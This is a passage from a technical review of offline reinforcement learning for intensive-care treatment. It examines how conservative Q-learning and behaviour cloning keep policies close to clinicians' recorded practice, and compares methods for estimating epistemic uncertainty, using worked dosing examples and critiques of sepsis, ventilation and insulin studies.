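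Settings other than α also matter. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) improved CQL significantly by changing the number of sampled actions, the learning rate and one component of the network. Fujimoto and Gu also found that, near the end of training, the results of every offline algorithm they examined varied a lot from one evaluation to the next. A team that can't test its policy therefore also has to guess when to stop training.

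Checking the policy on held-out patients gives the least information about the actions with the fewest patients, which are the actions for which the choice of α matters most. In the three-dose example, a second group of 500 patients would include about five more who received C. If 75% survive on C, there is again a 24% chance that all five live, and the check would then support the same mistake. Distinguishing B from A is harder still, because their survival rates differ by only 2.5 percentage points.

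Recent work tries to vary the strength of the penalty with the data. *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) modifies IQL to be more conservative in states where several value estimates disagree. Upadhyay reports an average score of 85.2 on nine simulated robot tasks, against 81.6 for IQL. But part of the penalty still has a weight, κ, which Upadhyay found had to differ between tasks. With κ = 1, the score was 77.4 on one walking task and 13.7 on one hopping task.

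The figures for these two tasks don't support Upadhyay's conclusion that no single κ is best everywhere, because κ = 0 did better on both, with 82.5 and 58.1. Over four tasks, choosing κ separately for each gave an average of 59.4, compared with 57.7 for κ = 0 on every task, and each figure comes from a single training run. Upadhyay chose the weights using returns on held-out records, without running the policies. Those records come from the old policy, so using them to choose between new policies is off-policy evaluation, which is least reliable for the rare actions that the penalty is meant to control.

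## What closeness to recorded practice means, and what conservative policies recommended

Conservative objectives keep a policy close to recorded practice, but researchers measure closeness in several ways. A policy can be close because it chooses the same treatment as the clinician, chooses a similar dose, uses treatments in similar proportions, or merely avoids those that clinicians rarely gave. A policy that looks close by one measure can look distant by another.

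### Four measures of closeness

- The *agreement rate*, or concordance, is the share of recorded steps at which the policy picks the action that the clinician took.
- The *dose difference* is the average gap between the policy's dose and the clinician's.
- The *divergence* compares the policy's action probabilities π(a|s) with those of recorded practice, b(a|s). The usual version is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ π(a|s) · ln( π(a|s) / b(a|s) ), which is zero when the two are identical.
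- A policy *stays within support* if it gives only actions with support, set here at 5% of the recorded steps in a state.

In the three-dose example, clinicians gave dose A to 76% of patients, B to 23% and C to 1%. Suppose A is 0.10 µg/kg/min, B is 0.20 and C is 0.12, and C is rare because clinicians prefer round numbers.

| Policy | Agreement rate | Average dose difference (µg/kg/min) | KL divergence | Within support |
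|---|---|---|---|---|
| A for everyone | 76% | 0.023 | 0.27 | Yes |
| B for everyone | 23% | 0.077 | 1.47 | Yes |
| C for everyone | 1% | 0.034 | 4.61 | No |
| Random choice in the recorded proportions | 63% | 0.036 | 0 | Except for the 1% on C |

Giving everyone C is the most unusual policy by three of the measures, but by average dose it is slightly closer to the clinicians than a random policy that reproduces their proportions exactly. The random policy has zero divergence, but it agrees with the clinicians less often than giving everyone A does, because chance decides which patient gets which dose.

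The agreement rate also depends on how finely the researchers divide the doses. In the AI Clinician's action set, all three doses fall into level 3 (0.08–0.22), so every policy in the table would agree with the clinicians 100% of the time.

Divergence and support have a different weakness, which is that they depend on estimated probabilities. A chart shows which treatment a patient received, but not how likely the clinician was to choose another, so researchers have to estimate this. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) based its estimates on how clinicians treated the most similar recorded patients. If the estimate is poor, a policy can be close to it but far from what clinicians would do.

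The measures also disagree on real records. Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, compared two policies on MIMIC-III sepsis data, one trained with plain IQL and the other with a version that lowers the reward of a recorded step if few similar steps lie near it in the data. Plain IQL chose the clinicians' action more often (68.7% against 64.2%), and its doses were closer to theirs. But the modified version had the smaller divergence (0.0052 against 0.0057) and agreed with clinicians more often in the last few steps of a stay (86.4% against 75.0%). Wanjari gives no spread across training runs for these figures, so the small gap in divergence may be chance.

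Wanjari treats agreement between the policy and clinicians in the last steps as a sign of safety, because clinicians were then either preparing a discharge or responding to a crisis. This is reasonable for patients who went home, but for those who died, the agreement shows only that the policy would have given much the same treatment before death.

Average agreement across all patients can also hide differences between policies. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) trained two policies with an imitation term. Both showed high overall agreement with recorded doses, but the link between agreement and patients' outcomes differed markedly between them. For the policy that tended to give lower doses, closer agreement was associated with lower mortality and less pain. This may be because clinicians give lower doses to less ill patients, who would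 do better under any policy.

### Conservative towards data, or clinically cautious

In conservative Q-learning, "conservative" means staying close to recorded practice. The method lowers its value estimates for treatments that clinicians rarely gave, whether gentle or aggressive. This differs from clinical caution, such as preferring a lower dose when a high one could do harm, and in sepsis the two can lead to opposite recommendations.

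*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017) provides an early example, using a plain Q-network. It groups patients' time steps by SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment), a score that rises as organs fail. Physicians rarely gave vasopressors unless the score was very high, when they gave a lot. The network also recommended few vasopressors for less ill patients, but it kept doses low for the sickest. Raghu and colleagues warned against relying on the network for patients with high scores, and suggested that one cause of the mismatch was a shortage of such patients in the data.

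Kaushik, Kummetha and colleagues (2022), in *A Conservative Q-Learning approach for handling distribution shift in sepsis treatment strategies*, added the CQL penalty to the same network, with α = 0.1. They used MIMIC-III sepsis patients, with the AI Clinician's 4-hour steps and 25 actions. The reward was +15 for leaving hospital alive and −15 for dying there, with smaller rewards for changes in SOFA and in lactate, a blood marker that rises in sepsis. At SOFA scores above 15, the new policy gave high vasopressor doses, as physicians had done, so the conservative objective made treatment more aggressive.

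This is probably an improvement for most patients that ill, but that judgement comes from medical knowledge. If physicians had been overtreating these patients, the same penalty would have pulled the policy towards overtreatment.

Kaushik and colleagues show closeness only through histograms of the actions in each severity group. They give no agreement rate, no comparison with behaviour cloning and no off-policy evaluation, which they name as the next step. Histograms can match even when every decision differs. If 50 of 100 patients received a high dose and 50 received none, a policy that swapped the two groups would produce the same histogram and never agree with a clinician. A policy can also broadly match physicians' overall pattern and still recommend unusual combinations. In *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (2017), another study by Raghu's group, plain Q-networks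 recommended vasopressors sparingly, as physicians did, but favoured a medium vasopressor dose with no IV fluid.

They also found that mortality was lowest where physicians' doses matched the policy's. The AI Clinician showed the same pattern, even though clinicians had rarely taken many of the actions it recommended. The pattern therefore can't establish that a policy is sound.

On mechanical ventilation, closeness to the data and clinical caution happened to coincide. Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a CQL policy called DeepVent on the first 72 hours of ventilation in MIMIC-III. It sets three quantities, each in seven ranges, which gives 343 possible actions:

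- tidal volume, the air in each breath relative to ideal body weight
- the fraction of oxygen in that air
- PEEP (positive end-expiratory pressure), the pressure left in the lungs after breathing out

DeepVent mostly chose a PEEP of 0–5 cmH₂O, as physicians did, and tidal volumes of 5–7.5 mL/kg, within the usual recommendation of 4–8. Double Q-learning without the penalty spread its PEEP choices up to 15 cmH₂O and often chose tidal volumes above 15 mL/kg, which studies have linked to lung injury and death. DeepVent chose gentler settings because it stayed close to the recorded ones, which were gentle. Kondrup and colleagues compare the distribution of each setting separately, so it is unclear how often DeepVent would have chosen the same settings as the physician treating a given patient.

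The DeepVent study also tested its policy on patients with at least one extreme measurement, about a quarter of the total, and the recommended settings barely changed. The study counts this as evidence of safety. But a policy that gave every patient the same settings would also pass this test, and some unusual patients need unusual settings. A later CQL study, *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), tests its policy on a digital twin, a computer simulation of a patient. If the simulation is accurate, this can show whether a setting is harmful without assuming that common settings are safe.

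### Agreement on individual decisions

Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2023), in *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning model for ventilation control*, measured closeness in time. Their CQL policy decides every second whether to ventilate a patient waking from general anaesthesia in the operating room. The data are not from the ICU, but they are far more detailed than ICU charts. They had data from 14,306 operations at one hospital in Seoul, with 6.8 million one-second steps, and tested the policy on 406 operations from another hospital.

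In most cases, the policy and the clinicians differed for less than two minutes at the first hospital and less than one minute at the second. Waking took about eight minutes on average at the first hospital and seven at the second, so two minutes is about a quarter of the average waking period at the first. A per-second agreement rate would look high simply because ventilation usually stays on or off for many seconds in a row. In the cases that Lee and colleagues illustrate, the policy would have switched off the ventilator earlier or started manual ventilation before the patient deteriorated.

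The policy's estimated reward was higher than the clinicians' at both hospitals, and patients whose clinicians disagreed with the policy for longer also had longer periods of unstable breathing or circulation. However, a patient who takes longer to wake has more time for both disagreement and instability. Lee and colleagues did not compare the policy with behaviour cloning, so a simple imitation of their clinicians might have been equally close to recorded practice.

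Zou, Feng and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed agreement figures in *Realistic CDSS Drug Dosing with End-to-end Recurrent Q-learning for Dual Vasopressor Control*. They used data from eICU and MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III, on patients in a first episode of septic shock who were already receiving norepinephrine. Most of their policies output a norepinephrine dose of up to 0.5 µg/kg/min and a choice of whether to add vasopressin, a second vasopressor. Clinicians gave vasopressin in 38.8% of steps.

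| Norepinephrine ranges | Penalty weight α | Steps with vasopressin | Agreement on vasopressin | Agreement on norepinephrine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 71.4% | 55.2% | 57.1% |
| 3 | 0.01 | 76.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% |
| 5 | 0 | 96.3% | 39.7% | 26.4% |
| 5 | 0.01 | 84.9% | 43.9% | 40.3% |
| 10 | 0 | 92.3% | 42.4% | 13.3% |
| 10 | 0.01 | 92.8% | 41.4% | 16.6% |

A policy that never gave vasopressin would agree with clinicians 61.2% of the time, more often than any policy in the table. The policies in the table recommend vasopressin in most of the steps where clinicians did not give it. Agreement on norepinephrine falls partly because narrower dose ranges are harder to match, but with ten ranges and no penalty, the policy agrees only slightly more often than random choice would (10%). Policies that could change the norepinephrine dose only in small steps agreed with clinicians on vasopressin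 up to 70.8% of the time, but the policy that reached 70.8% matched the norepinephrine change in only 16.4% of steps.

The penalty had no consistent effect, probably because it was so weak. With rewards of +10 for survival and −10 for death, CQL in the three-dose example would still choose the lucky dose C at α = 0.01. The recurrent model reads a sequence of past steps and chooses only norepinephrine. It agreed with clinicians 24.5% of the time without a penalty and 20.4% of the time with α = 0.0001.

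Zou and colleagues highlight an improvement in expected reward more than three times that of a baseline. The baseline, their model with a continuous norepinephrine dose, gained an estimated 6.8 points over clinicians, compared with 43.4 for the recurrent model. They removed the conservative term from every model in this experiment, so the result isn't evidence for CQL, though it may support their choice of dose ranges and the recurrent network. They also did not report a comparison with behaviour cloning.

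### Recorded practice as a fallback

When a conservative method has too little data to prefer a new treatment, it falls back on what clinicians usually did. This is probably fairly safe, because clinicians can examine the patient and notice things that the chart leaves out. The records also show how patients fared under clinicians' care, whereas the value of any other policy is an estimate.

But a copied policy can differ from recorded practice in which patients get each dose. If clinicians gave dose B to the 23% of patients who looked as though they needed it, a policy that gives B to a random 23%, or gives everyone dose A, will not get the same results.

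The fallback also preserves any flaws in common practice. Suppose 900 patients in one state came from hospitals that use a certain ventilator setting, and 70% of them survived. Another 100 similar patients came from a hospital that uses a different setting, and 80% survived. With +1 for survival and −1 for death, the two settings have values of 0.40 and 0.60. Under the CQL formula, the better setting scores lower than the common one once α exceeds about 0.04. At α = 0.1, the weight that Kondrup and colleagues used with the same reward for survival, the common setting scores 0.45 and the better one scores 0.15.

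More data in the same proportions wouldn't change this. A rule that allows any setting with at least a 5% share would keep both and choose the better one. So two methods can both be "close to the data" and still make opposite recommendations, because their designers defined "close" differently.

Single-hospital databases, by contrast, may contain no alternative at all. Frost and Harris (2026), in *Insulin4RL*, warn that policies learned from their data, which come from one US institution, could entrench conclusions that don't suit many patients elsewhere. They add that a policy can look beneficial on old records but be harmful in use if care has changed since. MIMIC-III ends in 2012, so a policy trained on it defaults to practices that are at least fourteen years old.

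### What CQL adds to behaviour cloning

With a strong penalty, CQL chooses the most common action, which behaviour cloning finds without rewards, Q-values or a penalty weight. In the three-dose example, CQL improves on cloning only in the narrow range of α where CQL chooses B. A clinical study that uses CQL therefore needs to compare it with a behaviour-cloning policy trained on the same patients and actions, as in *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026).

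Of the four clinical CQL studies above, only DeepVent's includes a behaviour clone for comparison. Kondrup and colleagues estimated a value of 0.502 for physicians, 0.572 for the clone and 0.743 for DeepVent, out of a maximum of 1. A perfect copy of the physicians should score the same as they did. The clone may score 0.07 higher because it leaves out physicians' rarer choices, or because its score comes from a fitted model while theirs comes from actual outcomes. The 0.17 gap between DeepVent and the clone is a fairer estimate of what CQL added than the gap between DeepVent and the physicians, but its reliability depends on the off-policy evaluation.

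It is also hard to tell where that gain comes from. DeepVent discounts by 0.75 per step, so survival ten steps later counts for only 6% of its full reward. A version trained on survival alone still scored 0.729. Early in a stay, the differences in value that this version assigns to treatments must be small compared with a penalty weight of 0.1, so it should choose common settings much as a clone does. Kondrup and colleagues don't report how often DeepVent and the clone differ.

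*Insulin4RL* reports a more recent comparison, on 12,209 ICU patients who received insulin infusions and about 376,000 dosing decisions. At each decision, clinicians could leave the infusion alone, stop it or change its rate. The clone predicted these choices well. Given one step at which clinicians stopped the infusion and one at which they did not, it ranked the pair correctly 94% of the time. It did so 82% of the time for pairs in which clinicians left the infusion alone at only one of the two steps. Its predicted doses differed from the clinicians' by an average of 0.61 units per hour.

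Frost and Harris then trained IQL and CQL (α = 1.0), and both had higher estimated returns than the clone. They show the gain only in a graph and don't report how often either policy agreed with clinicians, so readers can't tell how far the policies departed from practice to achieve it. The reward is also based on the next blood glucose reading rather than survival. The algorithms therefore get feedback on every decision, which makes real improvements easier to find than in sepsis, where most of the reward comes at the end.

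The evidence on vasopressors is more limited. In the master's thesis *Evaluating Offline Reinforcement Learning for Vasopressor Management in the ICU*, Chun (2026) found that cloning followed clinicians' decisions fairly accurately, CQL performed comparably, and BCQ departed systematically from what clinicians did. The confidence intervals of the estimated values overlapped, so the thesis doesn't show a gain from either CQL or BCQ.

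Tests on simulated robots give a clearer result because researchers can run the policies. In Wanjari's tests on data from agents still in training, CQL scored between 45 and 83 on three tasks, while behaviour cloning scored between 28 and 52. Those data contain many poor actions, which behaviour cloning copies. Wanjari also claims that IQL "collapses" to behaviour cloning on the sepsis data, but the sepsis results include no cloned policy for comparison.

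Some researchers have concluded that imitation is a sensible starting point. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) proposes building policies from the treatments that clinicians chose most often in each state, optionally using recorded outcomes to choose among them. Such policies are not guaranteed to beat current practice, but many patients in the records will have received the recommended treatment, so researchers can use their outcomes to check the recommendations.

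## Epistemic uncertainty and the ways to estimate it

CQL and BCQ account for the share of patients who received a treatment, but not the number. Epistemic uncertainty is how far a value could be off for lack of data, so an estimate of it should depend on that number. The guarantee for pessimistic policies holds only if the uncertainty estimate is valid.

### What the term means

Suppose a fraction p of patients survive on a given dose. Nobody knows p, but the records make some values more plausible than others. The variance of the next patient's return G then has two parts:

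Var(G) = Var( E[G | p] ) + E[ Var(G | p) ]

The first part, the epistemic uncertainty, measures how much the average return varies across the plausible values of p. It shrinks towards zero as more patients receive the dose. The second part, the aleatoric uncertainty, is the variation between patients that would remain even if p were known.

The split requires a starting belief about p. If every survival rate is equally plausible before any patient is treated, the three doses have these variances:

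| Dose | Epistemic | Aleatoric | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (304 of 380 survived) | 0.002 | 0.642 | 0.644 |
| B (95 of 115 survived) | 0.005 | 0.584 | 0.589 |
| C (5 of 5 survived) | 0.061 | 0.429 | 0.490 |

Dose C has by far the largest epistemic variance but the smallest total variance. A method that penalised total variance would therefore favour dose C, which has data from only five patients.

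*Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the two kinds of uncertainty by looking at predictions for several cases at once. If the survival rate is already known, one patient's outcome doesn't change the forecast for the next. In the example, one death would lower predicted survival from 86% to 75% on C, but only from 79.8% to 79.6% on A. An ordinary network outputs one probability per patient, which can't express this difference. The paper proves that a model can predict single cases accurately and still lead to decisions no better than random guessing.

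More data reduce epistemic uncertainty about an action only if they include similar situations in which it was taken. Another 10,000 patients on dose A would not reduce the uncertainty about dose C. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chenreddy and Delage, 2026) gives the example of a machine that wears out. A cautious operator always replaces it early, so even a very long log contains little about running it when worn. Similarly, the records of the sickest ICU patients contain little about less aggressive treatment, because nearly all of these patients were treated aggressively.

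### Noise, the spread of returns, and rarity

Festor, Luise and colleagues (2021), in *Enabling risk-aware Reinforcement Learning for medical interventions through uncertainty decomposition*, describe what each kind of uncertainty would mean at the bedside. If many similar patients received the same treatment and half of them died, aleatoric uncertainty is high and epistemic uncertainty is low. Clinicians should watch such a patient closely, but the recommendation may be sound. If clinicians have rarely given the recommended drug to similar patients, epistemic uncertainty is high and they should put little weight on the recommendation.

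*Distributional reinforcement learning* estimates the whole distribution of returns instead of its average. The width of that distribution measures how much outcomes vary, not how uncertain the estimated average is. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) illustrates the difference with a coin. After many tosses, the belief about the coin's bias narrows around one half, while the learned distribution of outcomes stays split between heads and tails. Likewise, if half of 10,000 ICU patients in some state survive, the learned returns stay split between +1 and −1 although the average is known almost exactly. The width can also understate uncertainty. All five patients given dose C survived, so the learned distribution is a single spike at +1 with no width, although five patients are too few to estimate the average precisely.

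Festor and colleagues use distributional reinforcement learning to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Their network estimates several quantiles of the return, and they consider many plausible settings of its parameters. Epistemic uncertainty is the variance of each quantile across those settings, averaged over the quantiles. Aleatoric uncertainty is the variance between the quantiles after each is averaged over the settings. They applied this method to MIMIC-III sepsis data with 752 states and 25 actions, and found high epistemic uncertainty only in the less visited states. That is encouraging, but a state's total visit count is a poor guide to how much data there is on each treatment. In the three-dose example, the state has 500 recorded steps, but one of the doses has only five.

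The rarity of a state also differs from the uncertainty about a treatment's value. For example, if chloride has no influence on how vasopressors work, a patient with a very unusual blood chloride level is in a rare state, but patients with ordinary levels still provide a good estimate of a vasopressor dose's value. A measure of rarity can't account for this unless someone specifies which variables matter. Osband and colleagues found that, in a simple linear problem, a bonus based on rarity was unrelated to the uncertainty about the best action.

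Conversely, a common treatment can have an uncertain value because of what follows it. In the earlier example, clinicians often gave treatment X, but its value depends on the best dose in the state it leads to. If that later value has a standard deviation of 0.25, the value of X should have nearly the same standard deviation. Osband and colleagues prove that one widespread training method loses this uncertainty. The method fits a mean and a variance for the earlier value by squared error, treating the later value as an independent random quantity. The best-fitting variance is then zero, so the value of X would look certain.

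### Resampling the records

The *bootstrap* estimates uncertainty by imitating the collection of new data:

1. Draw patients at random from the records, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original. Some patients appear several times and others not at all.
2. Estimate the Q-values from this sample.
3. Repeat many times, and take the standard deviation of the estimates as the uncertainty.

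Samples of ICU data should consist of whole patients rather than single 4-hour steps, because the steps of one stay are related. Each sample requires a complete training run, which takes little computation for a table of 750 states but considerably more for a neural network.

The bootstrap measures how much the estimate would change if different patients had been drawn at random from the same records. It gives standard deviations of 0.04 for dose A and 0.07 for dose B. Every resample for dose C contains only survivors, so every estimate is 1.00 and the standard deviation is zero. Subtracting two standard deviations from each dose's estimate gives lower confidence bounds of 0.52 for A, 0.51 for B and 1.00 for C, so the pessimistic rule picks C, the dose with the least data.

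Taking more resamples doesn't help, because no death on dose C exists to be drawn. The calculation needs some information from outside the records, namely a *prior*, which states how plausible each survival rate was before anyone saw the data. The uniform prior, also written Beta(1,1), treats all survival rates as equally plausible. Its effect on the average is the same as adding one imaginary survivor and one imaginary death to each dose. Another standard choice, Beta(½,½), adds half of each. The lower bounds are then:

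| Method | Standard deviations subtracted | A | B | C | Chosen dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 1 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 1.00 | C |
| Bootstrap | 2 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 1.00 | C |
| Uniform prior | 1 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.47 | B |
| Uniform prior | 2 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.22 | A |
| Beta(½,½) prior | 1 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.62 | C |
| Beta(½,½) prior | 2 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.42 | A |

At one standard deviation, the two priors lead to different recommended doses, although statisticians use both to express ignorance. Changing the prior moves the bounds for A and B by less than 0.01, but the bound for C by 0.16 to 0.20. The prior largely determines the answer with five patients but has little effect with 115.

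One could instead choose the prior on medical grounds. If dose C, 0.12 µg/kg/min, lies between the other two, its survival rate is probably close to theirs. Clinicians can dispute this assumption because it is stated as a survival rate.

### Deep ensembles

In a *deep ensemble*, researchers train several networks on the same task from different random starting points, often on different resamples as well. The estimated uncertainty of an action is the standard deviation of the networks' Q-values:

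U(s, a) = √( (1/K) · Σ ( Qₖ(s, a) − Q̄(s, a) )² )

Here K is the number of networks and Q̄ is the average of their estimates. The networks tend to agree where there are many records, because they all fit the same data, but they extrapolate differently where there are few or none. Their disagreement therefore measures how much the estimate depends on arbitrary details of training.

This spread can also vanish when it shouldn't. All the networks are trained on the same five survivors on dose C, so long enough training can bring each estimate to 1.00. Chenreddy and Delage point out that, without regularisation, the spread in their own training objective can collapse to a single value. They suggest stopping training early, forcing the estimates to stay apart, or adding a prior. The uncertainty reported for C may therefore depend on when training stopped.

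An ensemble has a prior even if nobody specified one. *Bootstrapped model learning and error correction for planning with uncertainty*, a 2020 paper on learning models of an environment, describes the random initialisation of the networks as a form of prior. The number of layers, the scale of the starting weights and the rescaling of the inputs also affect how the networks extrapolate. Together, these choices serve the same role as Beta(1,1) in the table, but nobody can tell just by looking at them what survival rate they imply for a rare dose.

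The computation an ensemble needs grows in proportion to the number of networks. More networks give better estimates, but Osband, Wen and colleagues note that most practical ensembles have ten or fewer.

### Random prior functions

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer make the prior explicit. Each member of their ensemble consists of two networks, and only one of them learns:

1. Create a network with random weights and never change it. This is the member's prior function.
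2. Perturb the data, either by resampling or by adding random noise to the outcomes.
3. Train a second network so that the sum of the two fits the perturbed data.

Far from the data, training does little to make the second network cancel the first, so the ensemble members differ. For linear models with normally distributed noise and a suitable penalty on the second part's weights, the method samples exactly from the Bayesian posterior, the belief that follows from the prior and the data.

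In the three-dose example, the prior function has no effect if each dose has its own Q-value and the members train on bootstrap resamples without any penalty on the weights. Each member's trainable part then cancels its prior function exactly, and all members estimate 1.00 for C. Adding noise to the outcomes and penalizing the trainable part preserves the prior function's influence. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.8, which matches a survival rate of 80%, and the prior values have a mean of 0 and the same standard deviation, C gets a value of 0.83 with an uncertainty of 0.33. Its lower bound, one standard deviation below that value, is 0.51, which is less than B's 0.57.

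If the prior values have a standard deviation of 2 instead, C's bound rises to 0.62 and C ranks first again. The wider prior increases the uncertainty slightly, to 0.35, but it also pulls the estimate less strongly towards zero, which affects the bound more. Smit (2021), in *Know what it does not know*, a master's thesis on offline reinforcement learning, also found that the weight given to the prior function strongly affected the estimated uncertainty.

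The method's only overhead compared with an ordinary ensemble is one fixed network per member. It also handles the problem with treatment X, because each member computes its targets from its own value estimates for later states. A member with a low estimate for the later state therefore also has a low estimate for X.

### Monte Carlo dropout

*Dropout* switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step, originally to prevent overfitting. Monte Carlo dropout continues this after training, running the same patient's data through the network many times with different units switched off and using the spread of the predictions as the uncertainty estimate. Of the neural methods, it needs the least computation to train because it uses only one network, but each prediction takes many passes.

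The spread of dropout predictions measures how sensitive the prediction is to missing units, which may depend little on the amount of data. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer prove that copying every record in the dataset any number of times leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. So dropout, like CQL, can't distinguish five patients from 5,000 if the proportions are the same, although an uncertainty estimate should.

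The user also chooses the dropout rate, and Smit found that this choice changed the estimated uncertainty considerably. A variant called concrete dropout tunes the rate from the data. Its approximation improves with more data, but there is no guarantee of how quickly, which matters most when few patients received a treatment.

### Epinets and uncertainty sets

An *epinet* is a small network attached to a large one. It receives the large network's internal features together with a random vector z, and its output is added to the large network's prediction:

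prediction(x, z) = base(x) + learnable(features, z) + prior(features, z)

The prior part has fixed random weights, as in the ensembles with prior functions. Each value of z gives a different plausible prediction for the same patient, so variation across z indicates epistemic uncertainty. If the prediction doesn't change with z, any remaining uncertainty counts as noise. Osband, Wen and colleagues call any network with such an input an *epistemic neural network*. An ordinary ensemble is a special case in which z is the member's index.

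An epinet saves compute because the large network runs only once per patient. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) uses 1,000 values of z for each prediction, with an epinet several orders of magnitude smaller than its base network. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Osband, Wen and colleagues report better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 networks, with fewer parameters than two such networks. They describe the design and scale of the prior part as essential for good performance. A hospital may have only five relevant patients, which is far less data for choosing that scale than ImageNet provides.

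Chenreddy and Delage bring epinets into offline reinforcement learning with ERSAC (epistemic robust soft actor-critic). They start from SAC-N, which trains N networks and gives each action the lowest of the N values. This takes the worst case for each action separately, even if no single network gives that combination of values. Suppose one network assigns dose A a value of 0.5 and dose B a value of 0.7, and another has the values reversed. A policy that gives each dose to half the patients has a value of 0.6 under both networks, but SAC-N scores it at 0.5.

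ERSAC replaces the separate minima with an *uncertainty set*, a region of plausible Q-values for all actions together, and evaluates the policy at the worst point in that region. The set can be a box, which reproduces SAC-N, or the smallest convex region containing all the networks' estimates, which gives 0.6 in this example. It can also be an ellipsoid computed from the mean and covariance of the estimates. If the epinet's output is linear in z, a formula gives the ellipsoid without sampling.

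On LunarLander, a simulated landing task, this version took 0.10 seconds per pass through the training data, compared with 0.35 for SAC-N. With only 1,000 recorded steps it scored 97, against 69 for SAC-N, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and a good reference policy 100. On CartPole, which requires balancing a pole, the two scored 77 and 76 with 1,000 steps, while the policies that had produced the data averaged 90. So better uncertainty sets sometimes help a lot when data are scarce, but they don't ensure that the new policy performs as well as those that produced the data. Chenreddy and Delage did not test on medical data.

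Chenreddy and Delage size the ellipsoid to cover 90% of the Q-values that the network itself generates, which is not the same as a 90% chance of containing the true values. In the epinet version, the size also grows with the number of actions. For a policy that always gives one treatment, the formula subtracts 2.1 standard deviations when there are two actions and 5.9 when there are 25, the number in the AI Clinician. A coverage level that works for a game could therefore be far more pessimistic for sepsis.

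### Ensembles with shared weights

Another way to reduce the cost is to let the members share most of their weights. Nguyen, Luu and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning*, store one weight matrix W per layer and two short vectors, vₖ and sₖ, for each member. Member k's weights are

Wₖ = W ∘ ( vₖ · sₖᵀ )

where ∘ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. In a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, W has 65,536 weights and each member adds 512. Ten members need about 71,000 weights instead of 655,000. The vectors start as random patterns of +1 and −1, so that the members differ from the beginning.

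On a Hopper dataset, Nguyen and colleagues' method took 17.8 seconds per training epoch, compared with 32.4 for CQL and 103 for PBRL, which uses separate networks with prior functions. It also used about half of PBRL's memory. The comparison overstates the benefit of sharing weights, because PBRL also samples unfamiliar actions during training and Nguyen and colleagues' method updates its policy only half as often as its Q-values. Sharing also has a possible drawback, because an error in W affects every ensemble member and so may not appear as disagreement among them.

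Like SAC-N, the method uses the lowest of the K estimates, so adding members increases the penalty as well as affecting accuracy. If the estimates are normally distributed, the lowest of two lies about 0.6 standard deviations below the average, and the lowest of twenty about 1.9. On one simulated walking dataset, the return was 0.19 with 2 members, 112.8 with 10 and 0.4 with 20. The estimated values were absurdly high with 2 members and absurdly low with 20. K therefore raises the same tuning problem as α in CQL, and Nguyen and colleagues searched for it between 2 and 20.

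### Distance and density

Some methods measure only how unfamiliar a treatment is, without using outcomes. Some use the distance to the nearest records, as Wanjari's modified IQL does. Others use a density model, which estimates how common each combination of state and action is. Smit also tested *orthonormal certificates*, a set of small functions trained to output zero on the recorded data, so that larger outputs indicate unfamiliar cases. These methods need only one extra model or a search through the records, so they usually take less computation than an ensemble.

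They at least detect that dose C is rare, which the bootstrap does not. But rarity is hard to convert into units of return. Smit had to rescale the certificates' output by hand because its scale was unrelated to the quantity of interest. For a table, a natural penalty is c/√n, where n is the number of patients and c is a constant. In the three-dose example, the dose selected under this penalty is C if c is below 0.98, B if it is between 0.98 and 1.24, and A above that. With continuous measurements, the user must also decide what counts as similar, for example how many beats per minute of heart rate equal one unit of lactate.

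### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* turns the errors of any model into intervals with a stated coverage. The usual version, split conformal prediction, works as follows:

1. Set aside some patients as a calibration group and train the model on the rest.
2. For each of the n calibration patients, compute a score, such as the absolute difference between the predicted and the actual return.
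3. Sort the scores. For 90% coverage, take the one at position 0.9 · (n + 1), rounded up, and call it q.
4. For a new patient, report the prediction plus or minus q.

The interval then contains the new patient's outcome with a probability of at least 90%, even if the model is bad, though a bad model produces wide intervals. The method takes little compute because it needs only one trained model and a sorted list, but some of the data has to be held out from training.

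The guarantee requires *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the calibration patients and the new patient is equally probable. Successive steps from one ICU stay violate this, as do changes in care over the years. A new treatment policy also violates it, because the policy is meant to choose different treatments from those clinicians gave the calibration patients.

Even when the assumption holds, the interval describes one patient's outcome rather than the average return. In the three-dose example, about a fifth of patients die, and the model's error for each of them is at least 1.6. The 90% interval for a patient on dose A therefore runs from −1.0 to 2.2, which includes survival and death. More data wouldn't narrow it, because most of its width comes from aleatoric uncertainty.

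*UNIQ* uses the same calibration step for a different purpose. Upadhyay computes how far each value estimate lies from its target, the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and takes a high quantile of these gaps on held-out records. Dividing the ensemble's spread by this quantile makes the spread comparable between tasks but does not change the ranking of states by uncertainty. Upadhyay states that the result is a global scale factor, not a guarantee for each state, and that coverage holds only at the moment of calibration. Each target also includes the model's own estimate for the next state, so a value inflated by a few lucky patients can still have a small gap if the estimates are consistent with one another.

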